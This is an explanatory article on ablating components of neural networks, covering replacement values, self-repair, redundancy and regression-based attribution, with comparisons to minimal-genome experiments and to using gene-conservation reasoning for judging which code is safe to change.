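Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on an input that differs only in the detail being studied. For the sentence about Anna and Tom, that input could be the same sentence with three different names, so that no name repeats. The replacement then fits the rest of the sentence, but it may still carry some useful information about the original input. Someone also has to design a suitable counterfactual for every input, which is feasible for a narrow task but may be impossible for a behaviour as broad as writing clearly.

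### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson removed each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small in turn and measured the damage on the name task. The table compares the damage from each removal method with the damage from optimal ablation for the median component. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
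|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.59 |
| Activation from another input | 5.6 times | 0.83 |
| Average activation | 3.0 times | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

Neither zero nor the optimal constant contains information about the input, so lost information can't explain the extra damage under zero ablation. Spoofing therefore caused about 89% of the damage that zero ablation measured for the median component. The rankings matter more to someone choosing what to remove, and a correlation of 0.59 means that zero and counterfactual ablation would often select different components. Optimal ablation agrees closely with counterfactual ablation, a respected method, but there is no independent record of each component's true importance against which to check either method.

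Later comparisons found much less disagreement between replacing with zeros and replacing with averages for sets of components that clearly matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school mathematics problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros, the drops in accuracy from removing whole circuits of heads and MLP layers correlated at 0.97 between the two methods.

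The choice of replacement value affects rankings of single components more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed heads in GPT-2 Small one at a time to look for those known to act as backups for others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.69 when they were activations from other inputs, and 0.75 when they were averages.

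Zero ablation doesn't always do the most damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that counterfactual ablation of neurons associated with language in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points. Zero ablation did less than half as much damage, perhaps because a value from another input can give later layers wrong information.

For weights, it hardly matters whether the replacement value is zero or the average, because a matrix's positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so its average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared the two replacements in Gemma-3-1B and found that the KL divergence from the original model typically differed by about 2%.

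When researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else, the choice of replacement makes a large difference. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when researchers replaced the rest with zeros, but in only 3% when they used activations from other inputs. Zeros make the circuit look better because they also delete the components that suppress the predicted word. Results also depend on what counts as "everything else". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits made of selected connections between components. Keeping all of those components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 points.

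A weakness of optimal ablation is that its constants minimise the average damage and so give little weight to rare inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit reproduced 10.0% of the model's mistakes with optimal constants and 40.6% with activations from other inputs. The second figure is partly due to chance, since the task has only two possible answers and a noisy replacement will sometimes produce the same mistake. The noise also lowered agreement to 91.2% on the prompts the model got right.

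Anyone planning to change a model should test it with the same replacement that the changed model will contain. If a pruning tool deletes a neuron and leaves nothing in its place, zero ablation measures the damage correctly, including the part due to spoofing. The engineer may be able to avoid much of that damage by adding the neuron's best constant contribution to the layer's bias (a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output), which takes almost no extra computation. The importance score should also suit the planned change. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based scores that were good at predicting the effect of swapping activations were much less accurate for setting them to zero.

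Further training can repair some of the damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) points out that disabling part of a trained model is not equivalent to training a model without that part. An ablation study measures how much the trained network relies on a component, so it can overstate the damage that would remain if the component were removed and the network retrained.

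### Selective neurons are not always the important ones

Many neurons in image-recognition networks are easy to interpret because they respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, than to others. In a 2018 experiment, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons and measured the loss of accuracy. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that the loss had little relationship to how selective the neurons were. Most neurons had little effect on accuracy, and the critical ones were as likely to have no clear preference for any class as to have a strong one.

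But overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a selective neuron does. If a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes, losing one completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues also describe work by Zhou and others that measured the largest fall in accuracy for any single class after removing a neuron. By this measure, removing more selective neurons tended to do more damage, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

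More recent work on language models suggests that damage can be specific to a task if researchers choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. For example, removing the neuron circuit that Li and Subramani identified for a task damaged that task much more than others. But this isn't evidence that selectivity is a good guide, because they didn't choose the neurons by what made them respond.

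A component may also be selective for a concept only at certain activation strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared removing a feature entirely with removing it only when its activation fell within the range associated with a target concept. Both methods suppressed the target concept about equally, but the narrower removal did less damage to related concepts and raised the model's perplexity less. An engineer who tested only complete removal might reject a change that would be acceptable if limited to part of the range.

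### Why harmless removal does not make a component safe to edit

Khemais's example shows the most important limit of removal experiments for anyone who wants to edit a network, which is that a component can be harmless to remove but harmful to alter. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of change on individual neurons in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. It first used sparse autoencoders to count how many distinct groups of features each neuron was strongly connected to. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons were linked to only one or two groups, but a few "super-neurons" were linked to more than 500.

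The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by factors from 0, which removes it, to 20. They measured how far the model's next-token predictions shifted towards the meanings of the connected features. Removing certain super-neurons shifted the predictions less than removing neurons with fewer connections, but amplifying them often had a far greater effect. A study that only removed neurons would have listed these super-neurons among the safer ones to change.

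Part of this asymmetry comes from the design of the experiment. Removing a neuron with activation $a$ changes its activation by $a$, while multiplying that activation by 20 changes it by $19a$. But the same arithmetic applies to every neuron, so it can't by itself explain why the super-neurons had less effect than others when removed and more when amplified.

Qin and colleagues contrast the super-neurons with their own critical neurons, which did more damage when removed completely than when scaled by any other factor they tried. The two studies measured different things, since Gong and colleagues recorded shifts in meaning rather than perplexity or task errors. Their models were also tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how common such neurons are in the models engineers edit today.

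Removing a neuron that is nearly silent on the test inputs changes its activation only slightly, so the test doesn't show how larger changes would affect the network. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0.01 and a later layer multiplies it by 100. Removing the neuron changes the result by 1, but an edit that raises the activation to 5 changes it by 499.

Before editing a component, an engineer should test changes of the kind and size that the edit will make. Multiplying the component's activation by 0, 0.5, 2 and 5 takes only three more runs than removing it, and would reveal a component that is sensitive to amplification. After the edit, the engineer can record the component's activations on a wide range of inputs and check whether any fall outside the range tested.

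## Parts that can be removed singly but not together

Two components are redundant if an output needs at least one of them but not both, like the online shop's two checks for an empty basket. An engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that each can be removed, but removing both will destroy the output. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are a similar case, since the model collapsed only when it lost all four.

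Testing components in combination can reveal these cases, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million groups of four. At one second per test, the pairs would take about three hours, the triples nearly six days, and the groups of four more than six months. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which make 523,776 pairs, not counting pairs that include neurons.

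### Damage that later components offset

Researchers ran into this problem when they traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found a few "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads, which the paper calls "backup name movers", began to copy the name even though they did not normally do so. The paper also describes "negative name movers", which lower the score of the name that the name movers raise, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

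Such a response by later components is known as self-repair. Researchers measure it by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the score of the correct word. The total effect is how far that score falls when someone removes the head and lets the later components respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the later components have made up 0.3.

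McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both quantities in a language model with 7 billion weights. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted word. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted word's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

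One early explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They suggest that training may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair appeared in every model family they tested, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. Even for the same head, the other components could offset anywhere from almost none of the loss to more than all of it, depending on the word.

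Some of the repair came from the rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size before the final matrix leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, the correct word's score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

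where $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With an original score of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a divisor ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The rescaling has hidden more than half of the loss, although no component has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

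Other repair came from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. When that output disappears, so does the cancellation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often restored at least a tenth of the tested head's direct effect. The responsible neurons changed from prompt to prompt, so an engineer can't make one list of them that works for every prompt.

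A backup and a cancelling neuron can both make a head look less important than its direct effect suggests, but they have different consequences for deleting parts. Suppose a head adds 10 to the correct word's score. In one network, a later component would add the same 10 if the head did not. In another, a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds.

| Removed | Score with a backup | Score with a cancelling component |
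|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 |
| The head | 10 | 0 |
| The later component | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the backup makes two parts dispensable singly but not together. With a cancelling component, removing the head alone already does as much damage as removing both. But deleting the cancelling component first increases the damage from removing the head from 3 to 10, so an earlier test of the head is out of date.

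Main heads and backups are also not entirely distinct. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model on more varied text. A head that looks like a spare on one kind of sentence may therefore contribute to the intact model's output on another.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair is mostly cancellation that was already happening before the ablation. In their account, a component that seems to switch on after an ablation was already pushing against the removed signal, and the ablation only releases that component. Deleting a component can't test this, because it gives only one measurement with the signal and one without, so they varied the signal by degrees.

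They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the scores for the right and wrong verdicts. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and $m$ the midpoint between $a$ and its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

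$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the true and false statements, and −1 gives the neuron its activation from the opposite statement. Every ordinary ablation applies some dose on this scale, but the experimenter rarely knows which. For example, if the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. Both doses push the model further towards "false" than either statement would naturally. Replacing the activation with its average is close to neutral over a balanced set of statements, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for single pairs.

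At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution $E$ of later components. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A negative $E$ means that the component had been working against the right verdict. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

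Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its coupling to the core. In one neuron near the end of the Mistral model, own is −0.39 and $\gamma$ is −0.40. The neuron therefore contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is neutral, and about zero when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the first two values would think the neuron had repaired 0.40 of the damage, but its contribution still counts against the right verdict, only less strongly.

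Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, chosen because their weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "fake". They report that 68 follow the law, 52 with a negative slope (counterweights) and 16 with a positive one (relays). A component counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, so the 68 components respond to the core but may not respond in a straight line.

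Better evidence for the line comes from doses that weren't used to fit it. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. This counts against a sudden switch that turns on once the signal is low enough. But it doesn't show that the response is a straight line, because a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new ones considerably better. Beyond a dose of −1, most of the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fit.

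The strength of the coupling is also partly visible in the weights. The researchers compared what the core writes with what each component reads, much as Elhage and colleagues had done with whole matrices. The better the match, the stronger the measured coupling tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82 in the four models. Because this comparison doesn't require running the model, an engineer could use it to choose which pairs to test first. But it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, it misses influence that passes through attention patterns, and it correlates with a component's ordinary effect about as strongly as with its coupling.

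One neuron in Gemma shows why pairs of components need testing. On true statements, replacing its activation in the intact model raised the margin for the right verdict by 1.42, so the neuron seemed to be a hindrance. After the researchers reversed the core's signal, the same replacement lowered the margin from 1.55 to 1.08, a drop of nearly a third, so the neuron was now supporting the right verdict.

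Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had chosen the heads. Their change to two name movers could reach ten heads. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of the seven were backup name movers, but a negative name mover had the strongest coupling, seven times the next strongest. Two other backup name movers showed no measurable response.

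The main results come from one true-or-false task, read at a single word, and from components picked for their readable vocabulary. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, but this doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream, while swapping it may not. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a component could do nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their results don't rule out this kind of true backup, which is the most dangerous kind for someone deleting parts. The claim that self-repair has a single explanation therefore goes further than the evidence, though standing opposition seems to account for a large part of self-repair.

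### Inferring single contributions from joint removals

Instead of testing every combination, researchers can remove many random combinations and use regression to work out what each component contributed. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for component attribution via regression. For each input, COAR disables a random 5–10% of the components, records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits the prediction

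$$\hat{f}(R) = b + \sum_{i \notin R} w_i$$

where $R$ is the set of removed components, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the contribution of component $i$. The researchers tested three image-recognition networks on new random removals. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and real outputs, both for COAR and for scores obtained by removing one component at a time.

| Network | Components | Random removals | COAR | One at a time |
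|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The contributions were accurate enough to guide the choice of which components to remove. Removing eight of ResNet-50's filters cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy about the same. In a ResNet-18 trained to call any picture with a blue square an aeroplane, removing 25 components raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84%.

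COAR does better than single removals partly because it measures each component while others are missing. But it still adds up fixed contributions, and redundancy is a failure of addition. If $D$ is the damage from a removal, the interaction between two components is

$$D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

and an additive model sets this to zero. Take an output that is 1 if A or B is present and 0 if both are missing. If each random trial removes A with probability $p$, and B independently with the same probability, the best-fitting contribution of each is also $p$, because A makes a difference only when B is gone.

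| Removed | Real output | Prediction, 10% removed per trial | Prediction, 50% removed per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| A or B | 1 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

When each trial removes 10% of the components, the regression gives A and B small positive contributions, which is better than the zeros from single removals, but it still predicts that the output will be mostly intact when both are gone. Removing more per trial predicts the joint failure better but makes the other predictions worse, and in a real network it may break so much that the trials provide little information about any one part. Larger groups are even harder to detect because trials rarely remove all their members together. If each trial removes 5% of the components, about one trial in 400 removes both parts of a given pair, and about one in 160,000 removes all of a given group of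 four.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real networks aren't additive, but justify the method by the accuracy of its predictions. That is reasonable for random removals, but an engineer would choose the components with the smallest contributions. These may be the ones that have substitutes, so the predictions may be less accurate for the engineer's deletions than for random ones.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses a similar regression but needs far fewer trials. It assumes that only a few heads matter for a given task, and it fits the contributions with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. For $k$ important heads among $N$, in theory a number of trials proportional to $k \log(N/k)$ may be enough. The researchers compared this method with two searches of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. One search removed each head alone and chose the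 five whose removal did the most damage. The other, a greedy search, removed the head whose removal did the most damage, tested all the rest again without it, and repeated this until it had five. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost without the five heads each method chose.

| Task | Greedy search (5,120 tests) | Each head alone (1,024 tests) | Compressed sensing (100–200 tests) |
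|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy search did more damage than the single tests on all four tasks. This fits the idea that some heads matter only after others are removed, although the gap for programming is small enough to be due to chance. The regression is designed to treat such interactions as noise. It came close to the greedy search on swearing but fell well short on rhyming.

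The method's lists of important heads are also unstable. With 100 trials, it found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested one at a time on school mathematics, and with 300 trials it found about half. The researchers explain that two heads account for most of the performance, so the other three places are nearly arbitrary. This matters little for showing that a skill depends on a few heads, but it makes a low score poor evidence that a head is safe to delete.

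Another method, ProxySPEX, does estimate interactions. In a comparison on school mathematics, both methods were used to find five heads whose removal does harm. Removing the heads found by compressed sensing, with 300 trials across the whole model, did about as much damage (41.1 points) as removing those found by ProxySPEX, with 500 trials in three layers (41.9). This doesn't show that interactions are unimportant, because finding heads that can all be removed without harm is a different task, and ProxySPEX's developers had used ten times as many trials for their own searches.

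An engineer who plans to delete a particular set of parts can avoid testing most combinations by first removing the whole set. This test shows whether the parts can all be removed without breaking the tested behaviours. If it fails, although removing each part alone caused no failure, the engineer can put the parts back one at a time, removing each one again before trying the next. Any part whose return restores the behaviour belongs to the redundant group. For 20 deleted parts, this takes 20 more tests, compared with 190 for all the pairs, but it works only if a single group is responsible.

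### A bacterium with half its genome removed

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) tried the same kind of deletion on a living cell, aiming to reduce the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* to the genes it needs to grow. They based their first design on existing knowledge of the genes and limited data from transposon mutagenesis, in which pieces of DNA insert themselves at random and disrupt the genes they land in. The design did not produce a living cell.

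The team then disrupted genes more thoroughly and grouped them by how the disruption affected growth. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports the number of genes in each group.

| Effect of losing the gene | Genes |
|---|---|
| The cell cannot grow | 240 |
| Severe growth defect | 48 |
| Impaired growth | 126 |
| Minimal growth defect | 55 |
| None seen | 432 |

The three middle rows hold 229 genes that a cell can lose one at a time and still survive, though with some impairment. Hutchison and colleagues blamed the failure of the first design on genes of this kind, which they call quasi-essential. Many of them would have seemed safe to remove in a test of survival alone, but a cell can't survive an unlimited number of small impairments. An additive model could in principle predict this kind of failure if someone had measured the small impairments.

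Other genes formed synthetic lethal pairs, meaning that the cell can lose either gene but dies if it loses both. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, the team obtained a living cell by keeping the quasi-essential genes and not deleting both members of any such pair. After another round of disruption and deletion, the final version had lost 428 genes and 51% of its DNA. The deletions also slowed its growth, and it took about three hours to double in number, compared with one hour for the original.

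The exact functions of 149 of the remaining genes, about 31%, were unknown. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that biologists could not assign 79 of these to even a broad category of function. Deleting genes because they had no known purpose would have killed the cell. A later study, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, still puts the share of unexplained genes at about 15%. The same study notes that which genes are necessary depends on what the cell is fed, so some of the 428 that the team removed might be essential outside a rich laboratory medium.

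## Whether code that rarely changes is code that must not change

Deleting parts and testing what is left is slow, even for a bacterium with fewer than a thousand genes. Geneticists can also get evidence more easily by comparing genomes. If a stretch of DNA has stayed the same for millions of years while the DNA around it changed, animals with an altered copy probably died or left fewer offspring. Gross (2007), in *Are “Ultraconserved” Genetic Elements Really Indispensable?*, describes this as a guiding principle of the method: sequences that vary little between species have probably survived because they do something important.

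Version control keeps a similar history for software. A programmer could rank functions by how rarely they have changed and treat the most stable ones as the most dangerous to modify. The ranking requires no tests and no knowledge of what the code does, so it is attractive for a codebase whose authors have left. But it is useful only if code stays the same for the same reason DNA does.

### What geneticists mean by conserved

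A gene may look stable simply because few mutations have hit it. To allow for this, geneticists compare two kinds of change within the same gene. Some changes to a DNA letter alter the protein that the gene encodes, while others are silent. Natural selection mostly ignores the silent changes, so they show roughly how often mutations have occurred. The usual measure is

$$\frac{d_N}{d_S} = \frac{\text{changes per site where a change alters the protein}}{\text{changes per site where a change is silent}}$$

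Suppose a human gene and its mouse counterpart differ at 40% of the silent sites but only 2% of the protein-altering ones. The ratio is 0.05, so mutations were common and selection removed nearly all of those that altered the protein. If the genes differ at 2% of both kinds of site, the ratio is 1. The protein has changed just as little, but there is no sign that selection protected it.

Sterner, Elliott and Wideman (2023), in *An account of conserved functions*, make the same requirement part of their definition. For a trait to have a conserved function in a group of species, the species must have inherited it from a common ancestor, and it must have helped them survive or reproduce in the same way. The trait must also have varied, and natural selection must have acted against the variants. They point out that a trait can stay the same for other reasons. Redundancy may hide the effects of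 mutations, for example, or the lineages that varied may have died out by chance.

Even in genetics, the link between importance and slow change is weak. *Origins and impact of constraints in evolution of gene families* (2006) describes only a slight tendency for essential genes to evolve more slowly than others.

Version history seldom shows whether a function stayed the same because changes to it were rejected or because nobody tried to change it. If a programmer edits the function, sees the tests fail and gives up, the attempt usually leaves no trace in the history.

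### A conservation score for functions

In May 2026 the blogger Skarlinski applied the genetic reasoning to code in *Does evolution conserve software code in a similar way to genes?* (Little Leaps). The method counts a commit as a trial for a function if it changes that function or any function that calls it directly. The function survives the trial if its own code stays the same, ignoring trivial edits such as renames and documentation changes.

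If a function has survived $k$ of $n$ trials, its unknown chance of surviving a trial, $p$, has the distribution

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1)$$

This follows from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any trials. The score is the 5% lower bound, the value that $p$ exceeds with 95% probability. Skarlinski chose the lower bound because surviving 100 trials is much better evidence of stability than surviving two.

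| Function | Trials | Survived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert_allclose`, which checks that two sets of numbers nearly match | 527 | 526 | 0.99 |
| `get_path_param_names`, which finds the variable parts of a web address | 46 | 42 | 0.82 |
| An imaginary function with few callers | 5 | 5 | 0.61 |

The imaginary function has never changed, but it ranks well below one that has changed four times. A function that has never changed in $n$ trials scores $0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, so it needs 14 trials to rank above `get_path_param_names`. Most trials come from edits to callers, so the ranking favours heavily called functions by construction.

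Skarlinski ranked the functions of four Python libraries and had a language model pick out the general-purpose utilities.

| Library | Utilities in the top 50 | Utilities in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 19 (38%) | 37 (19%) |
| Pydantic | 36 (72%) | 87 (44%) |
| Scikit-learn | 42 (84%) | 113 (57%) |
| SQLAlchemy | 23 (46%) | 54 (27%) |
| All four | 120 of 200 (60%) | 291 of 800 (36%) |

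For comparison, Skarlinski ranked about 15,000 human genes by $d_N/d_S$ against their mouse counterparts. Of the 1,000 most conserved, 56% were active at similar levels in all tissues, compared with about 44% of all genes. Skarlinski concludes that the most conserved parts of programs and genomes have a similar purpose.

The software half of this comparison is close to circular, because the language model looked for utilities used across the library, and such functions have many callers, which raises their score. The post also doesn't report how common utilities are across the four libraries, although the fall from 60% to 36% suggests that they are rarer further down the list. Above all, Skarlinski did not test whether changing a high-scoring function breaks more than changing a low-scoring one.

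A function can even get a score that makes it look safer to change because changing it broke the program. Suppose a function has survived 20 trials out of 20, for a score of 0.87. A programmer then changes it, breaks the program and restores the old version in a second commit. This reversal is the closest thing in software to selection against a mutation, and a geneticist would take it as a sign that the function matters. But the two commits count as two more trials that the function failed to survive, so its score falls to 0.75.

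The trivial edits that Skarlinski discarded might improve the score, because they could serve as silent mutations. If programmers have often tidied a function's comments and names but left its logic alone, they have at least looked at it and seen no need to change the logic, whereas a function with no edits at all may never have been read.

Mutation testing could show whether the score predicts damage. A researcher could plant the same kinds of fault in high-scoring and low-scoring functions with equal numbers of callers, then count the failed tests. Without matching the number of callers, the experiment would only confirm that a fault in a widely used function affects a lot of code.

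### Linux's most connected functions change quickly

*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010) compared the call graph of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the network of genes that switch other genes on or off in the bacterium *E. coli*. The call graph had 12,391 functions, according to Zimmer's *Linux Versus E. coli* (2010).

They sorted both networks into three levels. Gerstein's slides covering the study, *Biological Network Analysis* (2009), give the share of components at each level.

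| Level | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Top: controls others, and nothing controls it | 4.6% | 29.6% |
| Middle: controls others, and something controls it | 5.1% | 58.2% |
| Bottom: controls nothing | 90.2% | 12.3% |

In *E. coli*, the hubs (the most connected components) are a few regulators that each control many genes. In Linux, they are general-purpose functions such as `printk`, which code throughout the kernel calls to print messages. A module here is a top-level component together with everything below it. On average, two Linux modules shared 80.7% of their functions, while two *E. coli* modules shared 4.3% of their genes. The most reused function in Linux belonged to 87.5% of all modules.

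A fault in such a function could affect most of the kernel, so by the genetic inference these functions should change the least. The study found that bacterial hubs are tightly constrained, but that Linux's most connected functions change quickly. The researchers attribute this to continual fine-tuning by programmers. Gerstein says a change in any module may require a compensating change in a general-purpose function that the module uses. Programmers can also edit a function and its callers in one commit, whereas a cell would need several helpful mutations at about the same time.

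The opposite rule, that important code changes quickly, would be no safer. The functions that persisted from release to release fell into two groups, one that hardly changed and one that changed fast. Gerstein also reports a rank correlation of 0.25, apparently between how widely functions are reused and how quickly they change. The correlation is highly statistically significant but too weak to predict much about a single function. Miyakawa (2016), in a master's thesis on the kernel's networking code, found that the core functions changed little during development, although new components always used them.

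Some of the disagreement with Skarlinski may come from what each study counted. Skarlinski's score would be 0.94 for a function that has changed 20 times in 500 trials and 0.42 for one that has changed once in five. If both functions are the same age, ranking them by changes per year would reverse the order. A heavily used function can therefore look stable relative to the activity around it and still be among the most frequently edited in the codebase.

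### Parts that turn up everywhere

Conservation can also mean that a component recurs in many separately assembled systems, even if its code changes. Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, studied the genes of about 500 bacterial species and the software packages on more than 2 million Linux computers. Components tended to be more common when they had more components depending on them in total, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for Linux packages and 0.30 for enzymes, the proteins that carry out a cell's chemistry.

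Some correlation is inevitable in Linux, because installing a package also installs everything it depends on. If users picked packages at random, a component's frequency would be roughly proportional to its total dependents. But real users have preferences, so a popular game may be installed on many computers even though nothing depends on it. The correlation is weaker in bacteria partly because different enzymes can often make the same substance, so a species can do without one of them. When Pang and Maslov counted the substances instead of the enzymes, the correlation rose to 0.45.

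They also showed that a program can acquire a critical core largely by accident. In their model, a system grows one component at a time, and each new component depends on about two existing ones chosen at random. Early components accumulate dependents, both directly and through chains of dependencies. In a system of $N$ components, nearly everything ends up depending on about $\sqrt{N}$ of them, so a system of 10,000 has about 100 such core components. The model closely matched the distribution of total dependents in Linux. Removing a core component would break nearly everything, even though the core components in the model have no special merit.

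A component can also become universal without anything depending on it. Haegeman and Weitz (2012), in *A neutral theory of genome evolution and the frequency distribution of genes*, asked what genomes would look like if no gene affected survival. When biologists sequence many bacteria of one species, they find many genes that occur in only one genome, many that occur in all of them and fewer in between. The genes that occur in every genome are not necessarily essential, though they may appear to be.

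Their model has $N$ organisms with $M$ genes each. From time to time a random organism dies and a copy of another takes its place. At other times an organism picks up a new gene from outside and loses one of its own. If researchers sample $G$ genomes, the expected number of genes found in exactly $k$ of them is

$$g_k = \frac{M\theta}{k}\cdot\frac{G!}{(G-k)!}\cdot\frac{(\theta)_{G-k}}{(\theta)_G}, \qquad \theta = \frac{N\sigma}{M\rho}$$

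Here $\sigma$ is the rate at which an organism gains new genes, $\rho$ is the rate at which it reproduces, and $(\theta)_k$ means $\theta(\theta+1)\cdots(\theta+k-1)$. With 2,000 genes per organism, 20 sampled genomes and $\theta = 0.3$, the formula gives about 622 genes found in only one genome, 97 found in exactly ten and 735 found in all 20. More than a third of the genes in each genome are therefore found in all the others, even though the formula assumes that no gene matters. The organisms share these genes because they have a recent common ancestor.

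Haegeman and Weitz fitted the model to six species of bacteria. With $\theta$ as the only adjustable number, it predicted the count of universal genes well, but it predicted too few rare genes and too many of intermediate frequency. Letting the population grow exponentially or giving the genome a separate core improved the fit. The pattern of frequencies is therefore weak evidence for or against the importance of universal genes.

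Software projects inherit parts from common ancestors too. If a company starts each new project by copying a template, a settings file in the template will appear in every project, even if no program has read it for years. An engineer who finds the file in 200 projects should not count that as 200 separate decisions that it is needed, because every copy came from the same template.

### Perfectly conserved DNA that mice can live without

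The best test of the conservation inference comes from experiments on DNA that seemed certain to be essential. Humans, mice and rats share 481 stretches of at least 200 DNA letters that are identical in all three species, even though the human and rodent lineages separated about 80 million years ago. Most of these ultraconserved elements don't encode proteins, and many are enhancers, which raise the activity of a gene in particular tissues. Mutations do occur in them. *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation* (Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues, 2021) reports that rare variants are about as frequent there as elsewhere in the human genome, but common variants are scarce. This suggests that selection removes the variants before they spread, as Sterner and colleagues' definition requires.

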